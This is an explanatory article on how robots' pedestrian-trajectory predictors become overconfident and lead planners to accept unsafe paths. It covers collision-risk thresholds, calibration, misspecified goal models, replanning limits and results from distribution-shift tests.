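# Overconfident Pedestrian Prediction and Unsafe Robot Planning

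## How a robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk and plans around it

Robots that share space with people, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and indoor drones, usually predict where each nearby person will be over the next few seconds and choose a path that stays clear of those places. Overconfident pedestrian prediction is a failure of this method in which a person does something the software gave almost no probability, but the software keeps predicting a narrow range of positions. The robot then passes dangerously close to the person on a path it has calculated to be safe.

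The robot's software includes a predictor, which forecasts where a person will be, usually as a probability distribution, and a planner, which uses that forecast to choose the robot's path. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the predictor forecasts, typically a few seconds.

### One cycle of operation

According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), most engineers have built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules since the DARPA Grand Challenges, the American driverless-vehicle races of the 2000s. Cameras or lidar (laser ranging) supply raw measurements, a detection program finds the people in them, and a tracking program links the detections over time into a short history of each person's positions. The predictor uses that history to forecast where the person will walk. The planner compares candidate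 paths against the forecast and selects one, and a controller drives the motors or rotors to follow it. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

In the standard benchmark for pedestrian predictors, the predictor receives 3.2 seconds of a person's walking and forecasts the next 4.8 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds. A person walking slowly, at one metre per second, covers nearly five metres in those 4.8 seconds, which is more than the width of a traffic lane.

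Much of the robot's safety comes from replanning continually. It never has to follow a whole path that looked acceptable a few seconds ago, so a poor forecast does harm mainly when it stays poor for several cycles or when the person is already close. Some recent driving systems replace the separate prediction and planning steps with one large network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Wang and colleagues point out that such a network produces no explicit forecast, which makes its handling of unusual cases harder to check.

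### Two families of predictor

The simplest predictor assumes that a person will keep moving at their current speed and in their current direction. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) classifies this method as physics-based and distinguishes it from methods based on where people are trying to go and methods that learn patterns of movement from recorded tracks.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) presented an early goal-directed predictor in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. Their model assumes that people act efficiently to reach intended destinations. From recorded walking, it learns a weight for each feature of the surroundings, which reflects how far people will go out of their way to avoid it. Because the weights apply to features and not to particular routes, the model can still forecast movement after someone rearranges the furniture, or in a different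 building.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used a version of this method for a small quadcopter in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The software holds a list of possible goals, which are places that people in the room often visit. For each step the person might take next, it adds the length of the step to the distance that would then remain to the goal. The probability of a step falls as this total rises, and a single number sets how steeply it falls. The software repeats the calculation from each position the person might have reached until it has a probability map of the room for every moment up to the prediction horizon.

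This works with very little data when people walk to the listed places. But it does not account for someone who heads for a place that is not on the list, or who swerves around a coffee spill that the robot has not detected. Fisac and colleagues tested both cases.

Neural predictors do not need a list of goals. In *Trajectron++* (2020), for example, Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues trained a network on the ETH and UCY datasets, which record 1,536 pedestrians in four places, including couples walking together and groups that cross, form and disperse. The network treats the scene as a graph in which each person is a node, with an arrow from one person to another if they are near enough for the first to influence the second. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, summarises each person's recent positions and velocities, and another summarises the neighbours' movements.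 The network can also use a map of the surroundings and the robot's intended path. Including the path lets the forecast reflect how people may respond to the robot. The quadcopter's predictor did not take the robot's intended path as input; Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person would not react to the robot at all.

Trajectron++ uses this summary to assign weights to 25 modes, which are broad kinds of behaviour that it learns during training without labels. For each mode, it forecasts a velocity and its spread at every future step, then adds up the velocities to get positions. Its single most likely path was off by an average of 0.93 metres at the end of the 4.8-second forecast, compared with 1.59 metres for a simple linear fit.

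*MUSCLE-NET* (2026), a paper on a newer pedestrian predictor, describes how the field moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which relate distant parts of a sequence directly to one another, and then to diffusion models, which refine random noise into a plausible path. Flow matching, a related generative technique, is among the latest additions. Other predictors write coordinates as text-like tokens and have a language model continue the sequence. In *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Bae and Jeon (2026) refined one such predictor by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement with the recorded path and with five predictors that work directly on coordinates. Its average error on the ETH and UCY recordings fell from 0.22 to 0.20 metres.

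In the same comparison, Trajectron++ scores 0.31 metres and the best of the newer models about 0.20. These figures are only loosely comparable across papers, since Salzmann and colleagues had reported 0.19 metres for Trajectron++ on the same recordings. They also understate the error a planner faces, because the usual scoring lets a predictor draw 20 paths for each person and counts only the closest one. A planner has to choose before anyone can tell which path that will be.

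### What the planner receives

Older predictors output a single path, with one position per moment and no estimate of how far off it might be. Many later ones output a Gaussian for each moment, a bell-shaped distribution that can be drawn on the ground as an ellipse centred on the most likely position. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) describes this as one of the most widely used forms of output.

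A single ellipse is a poor prediction when a pedestrian might take either of two routes. Suppose a woman at the kerb will either cross the road or carry on along the pavement. A single Gaussian tends to centre on the average of the two, somewhere between the pavement and the far side, where she is unlikely to go. The third form of output addresses this by giving several paths with a weight on each, such as 60% that she crosses and 40% that she stays. Trajectron++ can output its single most likely path, a set of randomly drawn paths, or the whole weighted mixture of Gaussians. Language-model predictors can also give several paths with probabilities, according to the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

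### The collision-probability threshold

Given a distribution, the planner can put a number on the risk of a path. The rule that Fisac and colleagues used is typical of planners that take uncertainty into account: find the cheapest path to the goal, counting distance and time, subject to

$$P_{\text{collision}} \le P_{\text{threshold}}$$

They set the threshold at 1%. A threshold of zero would be impractical because a forecast may give a small probability to a very wide range of positions, and a robot that had to avoid them all could hardly move.

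For each point on a candidate path, the planner works out the set of positions where a person could be touching the quadcopter, enlarged by the furthest the quadcopter could stray from its planned course. It adds up the probability the forecast assigns to positions in that set at the moment the quadcopter would be there, and discards the point if the total exceeds 1%. It uses the highest total at any one moment as the collision probability for the whole path.

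That last step is a shortcut that tends to underestimate risk. If a path carries a 0.8% risk at one moment and another 0.8% two seconds later, from a different route the person might take, the path passes although its total risk is 1.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on constant replanning to detect the risk as it grows.

How strict the threshold should be is the designer's decision, and practice varies a lot. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues ran their planner with a threshold of 20%, backed by a fixed minimum distance from the centre of each forecast. Their formula is handy for seeing how much depends on the predictor. It approximates the collision probability by multiplying the forecast's density at the robot's position by the area within which the two bodies would touch. For a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a robot at distance $r$ from its centre, that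 gives

$$P \approx \frac{A}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the contact area, about half a square metre for a robot and a person who each have a radius of 0.2 metres.

With a 1% risk threshold and a forecast standard deviation of one metre, the robot has to stay about 2.0 metres from the centre of the forecast. Halving the standard deviation reduces that distance to 1.3 metres, even though nothing about the person has changed. If the true standard deviation of her movements is one metre, a robot that passes at 1.3 metres runs a risk of about 3.4%, but its planner accepted the path after computing a risk of 1%. The error comes from the forecast, not the planner's arithmetic. Fisac and colleagues point out that safety guarantees in this field hold relative to the model behind them, and that even "absolute safety" would be absolute only relative to that model.

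### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A neural predictor's training distribution is the range of situations from which its recordings were drawn, including how often each situation occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones in which the predictor is used. A single situation that lies outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues divide shift into three types, which can occur together. The inputs may change, as when a predictor trained on a university square is used outside a primary school, where people run and double back. The outcomes may change, with more people turning than before. Or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change, as when people approach a doorway the same way as before but veer off because the door is now locked.

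Researchers usually train a predictor on four of the five sets of recordings in the ETH and UCY benchmark and test it on the fifth, which shows a place that was not in the training data. This is a fairly gentle test, because the fifth set still consists of ordinary pedestrians in public places.

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it draws regions that it labels 90%, people should turn up inside them nine times in ten. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, about 39% of true positions should fall within one standard deviation of the centre, 86% within two and 99% within three. If fewer do, the predictor is overconfident and its ellipses are too small. An underconfident predictor draws ellipses that contain too many of the true positions, which causes the robot to make needless detours and stops.

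Calibration is measured on average, so a calibrated predictor can still fail consistently in particular situations. Suppose a predictor makes 1,000 forecasts with 90% regions, and 950 people walk straight on while 50 turn sharply. If the regions contain the paths of 900 people who walk straight and none who turn, the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong every time somebody turns. A calibration result also carries over to a new place only to the extent that people there behave like those in the test. Wang and colleagues add that motion prediction researchers have given calibration far less attention than generating varied paths, and suggest this is partly because the benchmarks do not reward it.

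### Randomness and ignorance

One of the two reasons a forecast can be uncertain is randomness in people's behaviour, called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two people walk up to the same corner at the same speed, and one turns left for the station while the other turns right for a shop. Their tracks up to the corner are identical, so more recordings of that corner will not help the predictor determine which way the next person will go. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes the small wobbles and hesitations of someone whose destination is clear.

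A man might step into the road to get round scaffolding, in front of a robot whose predictor was trained on recordings with no scaffolding in them. Most people would do the same, and a predictor could forecast it well with enough recordings of blocked pavements. The uncertainty here is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned and not mainly from randomness in the man's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trace it to thin or unrepresentative training data, inputs that leave out something important, and networks too small to capture the pattern. Missing inputs blur the boundary between epistemic uncertainty and randomness somewhat, since a turn at the corner that looks random from positions alone might be predictable from the person's gaze.

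*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a large part of the uncertainty in self-driving cars is random, and that learning from a finite set of driving logs adds further errors. A network can learn the random part from its recordings. If 60% of people at a corner turned left, it can give the left turn a weight of about 0.6. But it can't learn in the same way how uncertain to make its forecasts in situations the recordings don't cover. The weights on Trajectron++'s 25 modes add up to one for any input, including a scene with scaffolding, and training doesn't require the forecast to widen when the scene is unfamiliar. Engineers often address this with an ensemble, training several networks separately and treating disagreement among their forecasts as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. This requires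 extra computation and helps only when the networks disagree.

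## What overconfidence means, and how it produces an unsafe plan

A "wrong prediction" can mean an error, overconfidence, misspecification or distribution shift. These often occur together, but each can occur alone. Only overconfidence directly distorts the planner's risk calculation.

### Error, overconfidence, misspecification and distribution shift

An error is the distance between the centre of a forecast and the position the person reaches. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives a woman's sideways position a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and she ends up 0.6 metres to the left of the centre. Errors of at least 0.6 metres should happen about 23% of the time, and with this predictor they do, so this error is no reason to change the predictor.

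Overconfidence means giving some outcomes a lower probability than the rate at which they occur. Because it concerns frequencies, a single forecast rarely reveals it. Suppose 60% of people turn left at a corner, but the predictor's training recordings include only five people there, all of whom turned left. The predictor gives a left turn 95%. If the next person turns left, the forecast was right but still overconfident, because it gave 5% to everything other than a left turn, which happens 40% of the time. The corner has not changed since training, and the same network could have learned the correct 60% from more recordings.

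A forecast can also be overconfident in only some of its regions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested a recurrent network on one of the ETH scenes. Its 39% ellipses contained about 43% of the true positions, slightly too many, but its 99% ellipses contained only about 82%. A planner with a 1% threshold depends mostly on the outer ellipses.

A model is misspecified when it cannot represent the person's true behaviour. Suppose a man is walking to a drinks machine that is not on the model's list of goals but stands directly in front of an exit that is. Until he reaches the machine, each of his steps matches the forecast for someone going to the exit. Although the model is misspecified, its forecasts for the next few seconds are accurate and not overconfident.

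A forecast can still be right under distribution shift, a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a predictor has learned from recordings of walkers to extend a person's current velocity, and is then used on a jogger moving twice as fast as anyone in those recordings. The input is out-of-distribution, but the forecast is still right if the jogger runs in a straight line.

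The remedies also differ. More recordings would correct the forecast at the corner, but a goal-based model won't predict a walk to the drinks machine, however many recordings it has, unless someone adds the machine to its list of goals.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone's planned path runs one metre to the side of where a pedestrian is expected to be as it passes. They collide if she is between 0.7 and 1.3 metres from that expected position, on the drone's side. The planner accepts paths with a collision probability of up to 1%.

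If the forecast of her sideways position is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the computed risk is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{1.3}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{0.7}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a forecast standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the risk comes to about 0.26%, and the planner accepts the path. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the risk is about 7.6%, and the planner should have refused it. To bring the true risk down to 1%, the drone would have to pass about 1.46 metres away.

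Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the risk by about 30 because the positions where the robot and pedestrian would collide lie in the tail of the distribution, where probability rises very quickly as the distribution widens. The path stops being acceptable once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.3 metres, so an underestimate of a few centimetres can change the decision. The usual accuracy benchmarks would not detect the problem, since both forecasts have the same centre and therefore the same average error.

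Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, deliberately created this kind of overconfidence in simulation by understating the uncertainty in both the pedestrian forecasts and the robot's estimate of its own position. The small wheeled robot drove 36 metres along a corridor while simulated pedestrians walked past it and across its path. In the most crowded scene, the planner computed an average collision risk of 0.09%, but the robot was within 0.8 metres of a person in 4.8% of time steps. The study counts each of those steps as a collision. This definition is strict because it gives each person a radius of half a metre, so many of these collisions would be close passes in practice.

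The researchers also made the pedestrian forecasts too wide instead of too narrow. The average computed risk rose to 1.59%, while the robot was too close in 4.1% of time steps. The actual collision rate changed much less than the computed one. Even with these forecasts, the computed risk was too low, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the planner's own risk formula.

The overconfidence is more visible under log loss than under the Brier score. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (one for a collision, zero for none), was 0.047 with narrow forecasts and 0.035 with wide ones. Log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, was 1.04 with narrow forecasts and 0.13 with wide ones. The log loss for a collision is 4.6 if the planner gave it a probability of 1% and 9.2 if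 the planner gave it 0.01%, while the Brier score is almost one in both cases.

### Why wider forecasts are not always safer

Widening every forecast makes the planner more careful, but only up to a point. A very wide forecast spreads the probability so thinly that little of it falls in any one place, an effect Serfling and colleagues call probability dilution.

Suppose the drone collides with the pedestrian if she is inside a square 0.6 metres across, centred on the drone. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 2.4 metres in both directions, the computed risk is just under 1% even at the centre of the forecast. The planner would then accept a path straight through the place where she is most likely to be.

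In the simulation, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs when only the pedestrian forecasts were too wide, and in 67% when its estimate of its own position was too wide as well. The computed risk fell by half, and Serfling and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution. But widening the position estimate also reduced the success rate from 88% to 47% when the pedestrian forecasts were narrow. The experiment is therefore better evidence about uncertainty in the robot's position than about pedestrian forecasts.

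### Certainty away from the training data

Most Gaussian predictors learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gives high probability to what people did in the recordings. In one dimension, leaving out a constant, each recorded position contributes

$$\log \sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $e$ is the error of the forecast's centre. If the network uses one standard deviation for a group of similar situations, the total is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average of $e^2$ in that group. In other words, the network learns a spread that matches its errors on the training data. A network that has partly memorised its recordings makes smaller errors on them than it will make on new people. If those errors are typically 0.25 metres in training and 0.5 metres in use, the result is the overconfident drone.

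Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues describe another weakness of this method, which is that training may fail to balance the first term, which rewards narrow forecasts, against the second, which rewards wide ones. A network can often reduce the second term more easily by moving the forecast's centre closer to the true position than by learning a meaningful spread.

The formula does not constrain the spread in unfamiliar scenes. Two networks with identical losses could give standard deviations of 0.1 metres and 2 metres beside the scaffolding, depending on their design and training.

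*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) mathematically analyzes a common kind of classifier made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input moves away from the data in one direction, it eventually stays in a single region, where each class's score changes linearly with distance.

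The gap between the highest score and the others therefore almost always keeps growing, which makes the classifier more certain. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the training data.

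This result is about classifiers and does not carry over directly to pedestrian predictors. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also points out that real inputs are bounded, which limits how extreme the confidence can become, and people's walking speeds are bounded too. So the theorem shows only that a good fit to the recordings does not rule out a predictor being certain beside scaffolding.

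### When the true goal is missing from the list

A goal-directed predictor can become overconfident in a different way, as it updates its forecast from a person's steps. After each observed step $u$, it revises the probability of each goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The sum in the denominator covers only the listed goals, so their probabilities always add up to one. If a person's steps fit every listed goal badly, the division cancels out the bad fit. Suppose a person's steps have a probability of one in a million if she is going to the door and one in a hundred million if she is going to the window. Starting from even odds, the predictor gives the door 99%, as it would if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.009.

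Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, used a predictor of this type with two goals. It assumes that a person's heading varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. To see how quickly such a model can settle on a wrong goal, suppose that goal A is straight ahead, goal B is 90 degrees to the left, and the person is walking to an unlisted place 30 degrees to the left. All three are far away. Each observed heading is 30 degrees from A and 60 degrees from B, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by

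$$\exp\left(\frac{60^2 - 30^2}{2 \times 45^2}\right) \approx 1.95$$

Starting from even odds, the predictor gives goal A 99% after seven observations. With ten observations a second, that takes less than a second.

The resulting forecast is both wrong and narrow. At a walking speed of one metre per second, the person will be one metre to the left of the line to goal A after two seconds. If the model draws a new heading error every tenth of a second, the errors to the left and right mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the forecast sideways position is only about 0.27 metres. A drone that planned to be one metre to the left of that line would compute a risk of about 0.4%, although the person is walking straight towards that position. Bansal and colleagues also note that each step may be moderately likely under the model even when the place the steps lead to is very unlikely.

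This is an example of a general result. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a goal's predictions are from the person's true behaviour:

$$K(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{true}}(u)}{P(u \mid g)}\right]$$

The average is over the steps the person actually takes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) restates Berk's 1966 theorem that the probability eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves similar results for much richer models. If A has a smaller divergence $K$ than B, the odds in its favour after $n$ independent observations grow roughly as $e^{n(K(B)-K(A))}$. This growth depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the probability the predictor assigns to A can approach 1 even if both goals fit badly.

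*The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes a textbook case in which someone estimates an unknown average from $n$ measurements, assuming the measurements have a variance of one. If the initial belief about the average has variance $\tau^2$, the updated belief has variance $1/(1/\tau^2 + n)$. This formula includes the number of measurements but not their values, so a hundred measurements produce the same certainty whether they cluster around one value or fall into two distant groups.

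The effect also appears in other sciences. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, neuroscientists generated a wiring diagram from one model of brain circuitry and then removed that model from the list of candidates. The probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, generally those most similar to the missing one.

Two equally wrong hypotheses can end up with very different probabilities. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found that when models of evolutionary history are almost equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one strongly and reject the others. When a pedestrian walks midway between two goals, small wobbles shift the odds toward one goal or the other, and over enough observations these random shifts can add up to near-certainty about one goal. Bansal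 and colleagues found that a robot could collide with a person who walked between two modelled goals.

The theorems describe what happens after many observations, and a person crossing a room may provide few useful ones. But the software may overcount the evidence, because the update treats someone's heading now and their heading a tenth of a second ago as independent when the two are very similar. Doubling the camera's frame rate would then double the apparent evidence while adding little information about where the person is going.

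### Whether constant replanning repairs the error

Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to make up for their approximate risk calculation, and it might seem to make up for an overconfident forecast as well. It can do so when the person is far away or the robot is quick. In general, though, replanning prevents the collision only if

$$t_{\text{contact}} > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{replan}} + t_{\text{move}}$$

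where the terms are the time left before contact when the person changes course, the time until the forecast reflects the change, the time to compute a new path, and the time the robot needs to get clear.

The last term alone can be too long. The quadcopter that Fisac and colleagues modelled moves at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, so it needs two seconds to move 0.5 metres sideways, roughly the extra distance the drone in the worked example needed. A person walking at one metre per second covers two metres in that time. If she turns towards the drone from less than two metres away, she can reach it before it has moved 0.5 metres, even if the software detects the turn immediately. Stopping would not help much, because nearly all of the closing speed comes from her walking. She might step aside, but the planner does not assume she will.

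A predictor also needs time to detect that its model is wrong. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly a predictor could reach a 90% probability that its model did not explain a person's walking. In their simulated bookstore, the model predicted that the person would go to the door. Even assuming that the person moved in whatever way would reveal the mismatch soonest, detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. It was slowest in cramped parts of the shop, where people might have to take the same first steps whether they were going to the door or somewhere else. It also took longer when the predictor started with high confidence in its model.

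These times depend on the set-up. The simulated robot observed the person about every 0.45 seconds, so the fastest detection needed two observations and the slowest six. More frequent observations might shorten the delay, though each would cover a shorter movement and provide less information. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot that replans more slowly than the best-case detection time cannot react quickly enough to behaviour outside its model.

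Replanning faster does not solve the problem if each new plan uses the same faulty forecast. In the example with the missing goal, every new forecast starts from the person's latest position but still has them heading towards goal A. The computed risk rises only as the person gets closer to the drone, and by then the drone may have too little time to move.

Bajcsy and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car turning left in front of an oncoming car that might turn or go straight. The self-driving car initially considered both options equally likely and followed a path that was safe in either case, then committed to a plan for only one. When it committed after about 0.33 seconds, the two cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 metres at their closest point, which means a collision. When it waited for the longest time the researchers calculated it could need to identify the other driver's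 intention, the cars were an average of 0.55 metres apart at their closest point, and the self-driving car finished nearer to its destination than when it committed early.

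## How learned pedestrian predictors behave outside their training data

Training does not determine how wide a predictor's forecasts become in unfamiliar scenes, so only tests can show how it behaves there. Researchers train a predictor on one set of recordings and run it on another that comes from a different place, contains riskier traffic or has slightly altered movements. Most of these tests measure how far the forecasts were from the positions people reached. Fewer check for overconfidence by measuring whether the predictor's stated uncertainty grew with its errors.

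### Average and final displacement error

The usual accuracy scores are average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the forecast and actual positions averaged over all people and all forecast steps, and final displacement error (FDE), which uses only the last step. For $N$ people and $T$ steps,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_{i,t} - x_{i,t}\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{x}_{i,T} - x_{i,T}\rVert$$

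where $\hat{x}_{i,t}$ is the forecast position of person $i$ at step $t$ and $x_{i,t}$ is the actual one. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a man will keep walking at one metre per second, but he stops at once. Over the usual 12 steps of 0.4 seconds, the error grows from 0.4 to 4.8 metres. His average error is 2.6 metres and his final error is 4.8 metres.

An average over many people can hide a large error for one person. If a predictor is off by 0.3 metres for 99 people and by 3 metres for one person who turns into the robot's path, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.327 metres. A predictor that is off by 0.33 metres for all 100 people scores slightly worse, although it never makes a large error.

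The scores also don't measure whether an error affects the robot. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) covers 17 papers, most of which rely on these two scores. It points out that a large average error doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, and that the final error doesn't account for the shape of the path before its end. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) gives examples from simulated driving, in which the robot drives no differently when it wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, but crashes when it wrongly predicts that a stranded truck will drive off.

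Counting only the closest of several forecast paths makes the scores look even better. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues report that a graph-based predictor tested on the ETH scene had an average error of 4.08 metres measured from the centre of the forecast, but 1.64 metres measured from the closest of 20 sampled paths.

### Calibration in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measure calibration as the share of true positions that fall inside a forecast ellipse minus the share that should. A negative result means the predictor is overconfident, and a positive one means it is underconfident. They tested several predictors, including DSTIGCN, a graph-based network from 2025, on four scenes from the ETH and UCY recordings.

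DSTIGCN was badly overconfident even when tested on the same scene it was trained on. When it was trained on 70% of the ETH scene and tested on the remaining 30%, its predicted ellipses should have contained 99% of the true positions but contained only 62%. The average across the four scenes was 77%.

The researchers propose a training loss that corrects the spread directly. It uses the squared distance between the true position $x$ and the forecast centre $\mu$, scaled by the forecast's covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the size and shape of the ellipse:

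$$D = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

If the Gaussian forecasts are right, the share of $D$ values below any number $c$ is $F(c) = 1 - e^{-c/2}$. Setting $c$ to 1, 4 and 9 gives the shares expected within one, two and three standard deviations. During training, the software estimates the actual share $\hat{F}(c)$ from the $N$ people present at a time step and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\hat{F}(c_j) - F(c_j)\right| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mu_i - x_i\right|$$

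where $c_1$ to $c_k$ are evenly spaced values. The first term penalises ellipses that contain too many or too few true positions, and the second keeps the forecast's centre close to the true position. The weight $\beta$ ranges from 1 to 4 depending on the network. A simple count of the values below $c$ changes in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the software replaces each value with a narrow bell curve before adding them up.

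The researchers tested DSTIGCN in unfamiliar places by training it on three scenes and evaluating it on the fourth. The calibration gap in the table is the absolute difference between the expected and actual shares, averaged over 100 confidence levels, with zero being perfect. All columns except the last show results with the standard loss, and errors are in metres.

| Test scene | ADE, familiar scene | ADE, unfamiliar scene | Calibration gap, familiar | Calibration gap, unfamiliar | Gap, unfamiliar, new loss |
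|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.157 | 0.274 | 0.183 |
| Hotel | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.073 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| Zara | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| Univ | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.111 | 0.255 | 0.191 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.109 | 0.196 | 0.152 |

Moving to an unfamiliar scene raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 11% and the calibration gap by 80%. On ETH, the ADE fell, probably because the other three scenes supply more training data than the small ETH recording, but the calibration gap grew from 0.157 to 0.274. Choosing between the two ETH predictors by ADE would therefore favor the one with less reliable uncertainty estimates.

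The new loss reduced the gap in three of the four unfamiliar scenes and increased it on Zara. Its average gap of 0.152 was still larger than the gap the standard loss produced in familiar scenes. Because the gap has no sign, the unfamiliar-scene results do not show whether the ellipses were too small or too large. DSTIGCN was overconfident in familiar scenes, so it was plausibly overconfident in unfamiliar ones too.

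Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also ran a simulated robot through 268 scenarios taken from the recordings. With the new loss, the robot reached the goal more often in 10 of the 16 combinations of predictor and scene, and less often in 5. Some of these changes are tiny. A fall from 95% to 93% on ETH, for example, is one run out of 44.

With DSTIGCN on ETH, the new loss cut the collision rate from 20% to 9%, even though the average prediction error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. Wider ellipses made up for the less accurate forecasts, but the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. All of these predictors were trained on the scene where the robot was driving, so the runs don't show how miscalibration affects a robot in a new scene.

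### Transfer between datasets

The four scenes all show ordinary pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) compared a much wider range of recordings. They trained a predictor called QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23 without any adjustment, which gave 552 pairs of training and test datasets.

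They also trained a separate network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the datasets were. QCNet's error tended to increase with the divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The pedestrian datasets were far from most of the others. The closest to them were uniD and View-of-Delft, which contain both traffic and many pedestrians.

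This suggests that recordings of cars are a poor substitute for recordings of people, which are much scarcer. The five ETH and UCY pedestrian subsets contain about 20,000 samples in total, compared with 576,000 in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of driving scenes.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. The Waymo data covers most of what appears in nuScenes, a smaller driving dataset, but nuScenes covers much less of the Waymo data. Retraining a predictor for a new place can also make it worse in the old one. Across 20 pairs of datasets, Westny and colleagues found that this loss tended to be larger when the datasets differed more, but with so few pairs, the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

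Some failures on new datasets come from the recording format rather than how people behave. A person walking at one metre per second moves 0.1 metres between frames at ten frames per second, and 0.4 metres at 2.5 frames per second. A network trained at the faster rate will therefore process a walker in the slower recording as someone running at four metres per second.

*OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) gave its network the frame rate as an input. On two unfamiliar datasets, the network's average error was 70% and 74% lower than an earlier pre-trained model's. The frame rate does not explain the whole improvement, because the new network also had a different design and learned from other data, including body poses. But the frame-rate part of the problem is easy to fix on a robot, since the engineers know its camera's frame rate.

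Other recent predictors also transfer fairly well. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports promising accuracy for two established driving predictors, Wayformer and MTR, on datasets they were not trained on. In *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026), a general motion model not specifically trained for prediction forecast the ETH and UCY pedestrians about as accurately as Social-LSTM, a pedestrian predictor from 2016. Both results are about accuracy, and a predictor can stay accurate in a new place while its calibration gets worse, as happened on ETH.

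### Training in Moscow and testing in other cities

*Shifts* (2021), an older test, measured both accuracy and uncertainty after a change of city, but for vehicles instead of pedestrians. It introduced a dataset of 600,000 driving scenes from the fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The predictors trained on dry-weather scenes in Moscow. The final test compared their performance on other dry Moscow scenes with their performance on a set that included Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor and wet or snowy weather. Each predictor received five seconds of movement and forecast the next five.

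For a group of five recurrent networks, the average error rose from 0.78 metres in familiar conditions to 1.01 metres in the shifted set, and the final error rose from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. Both errors are measured on only the closest of up to five forecast paths. Since the shifted set mixes new cities with bad weather, the results do not show how much each contributed to the increase.

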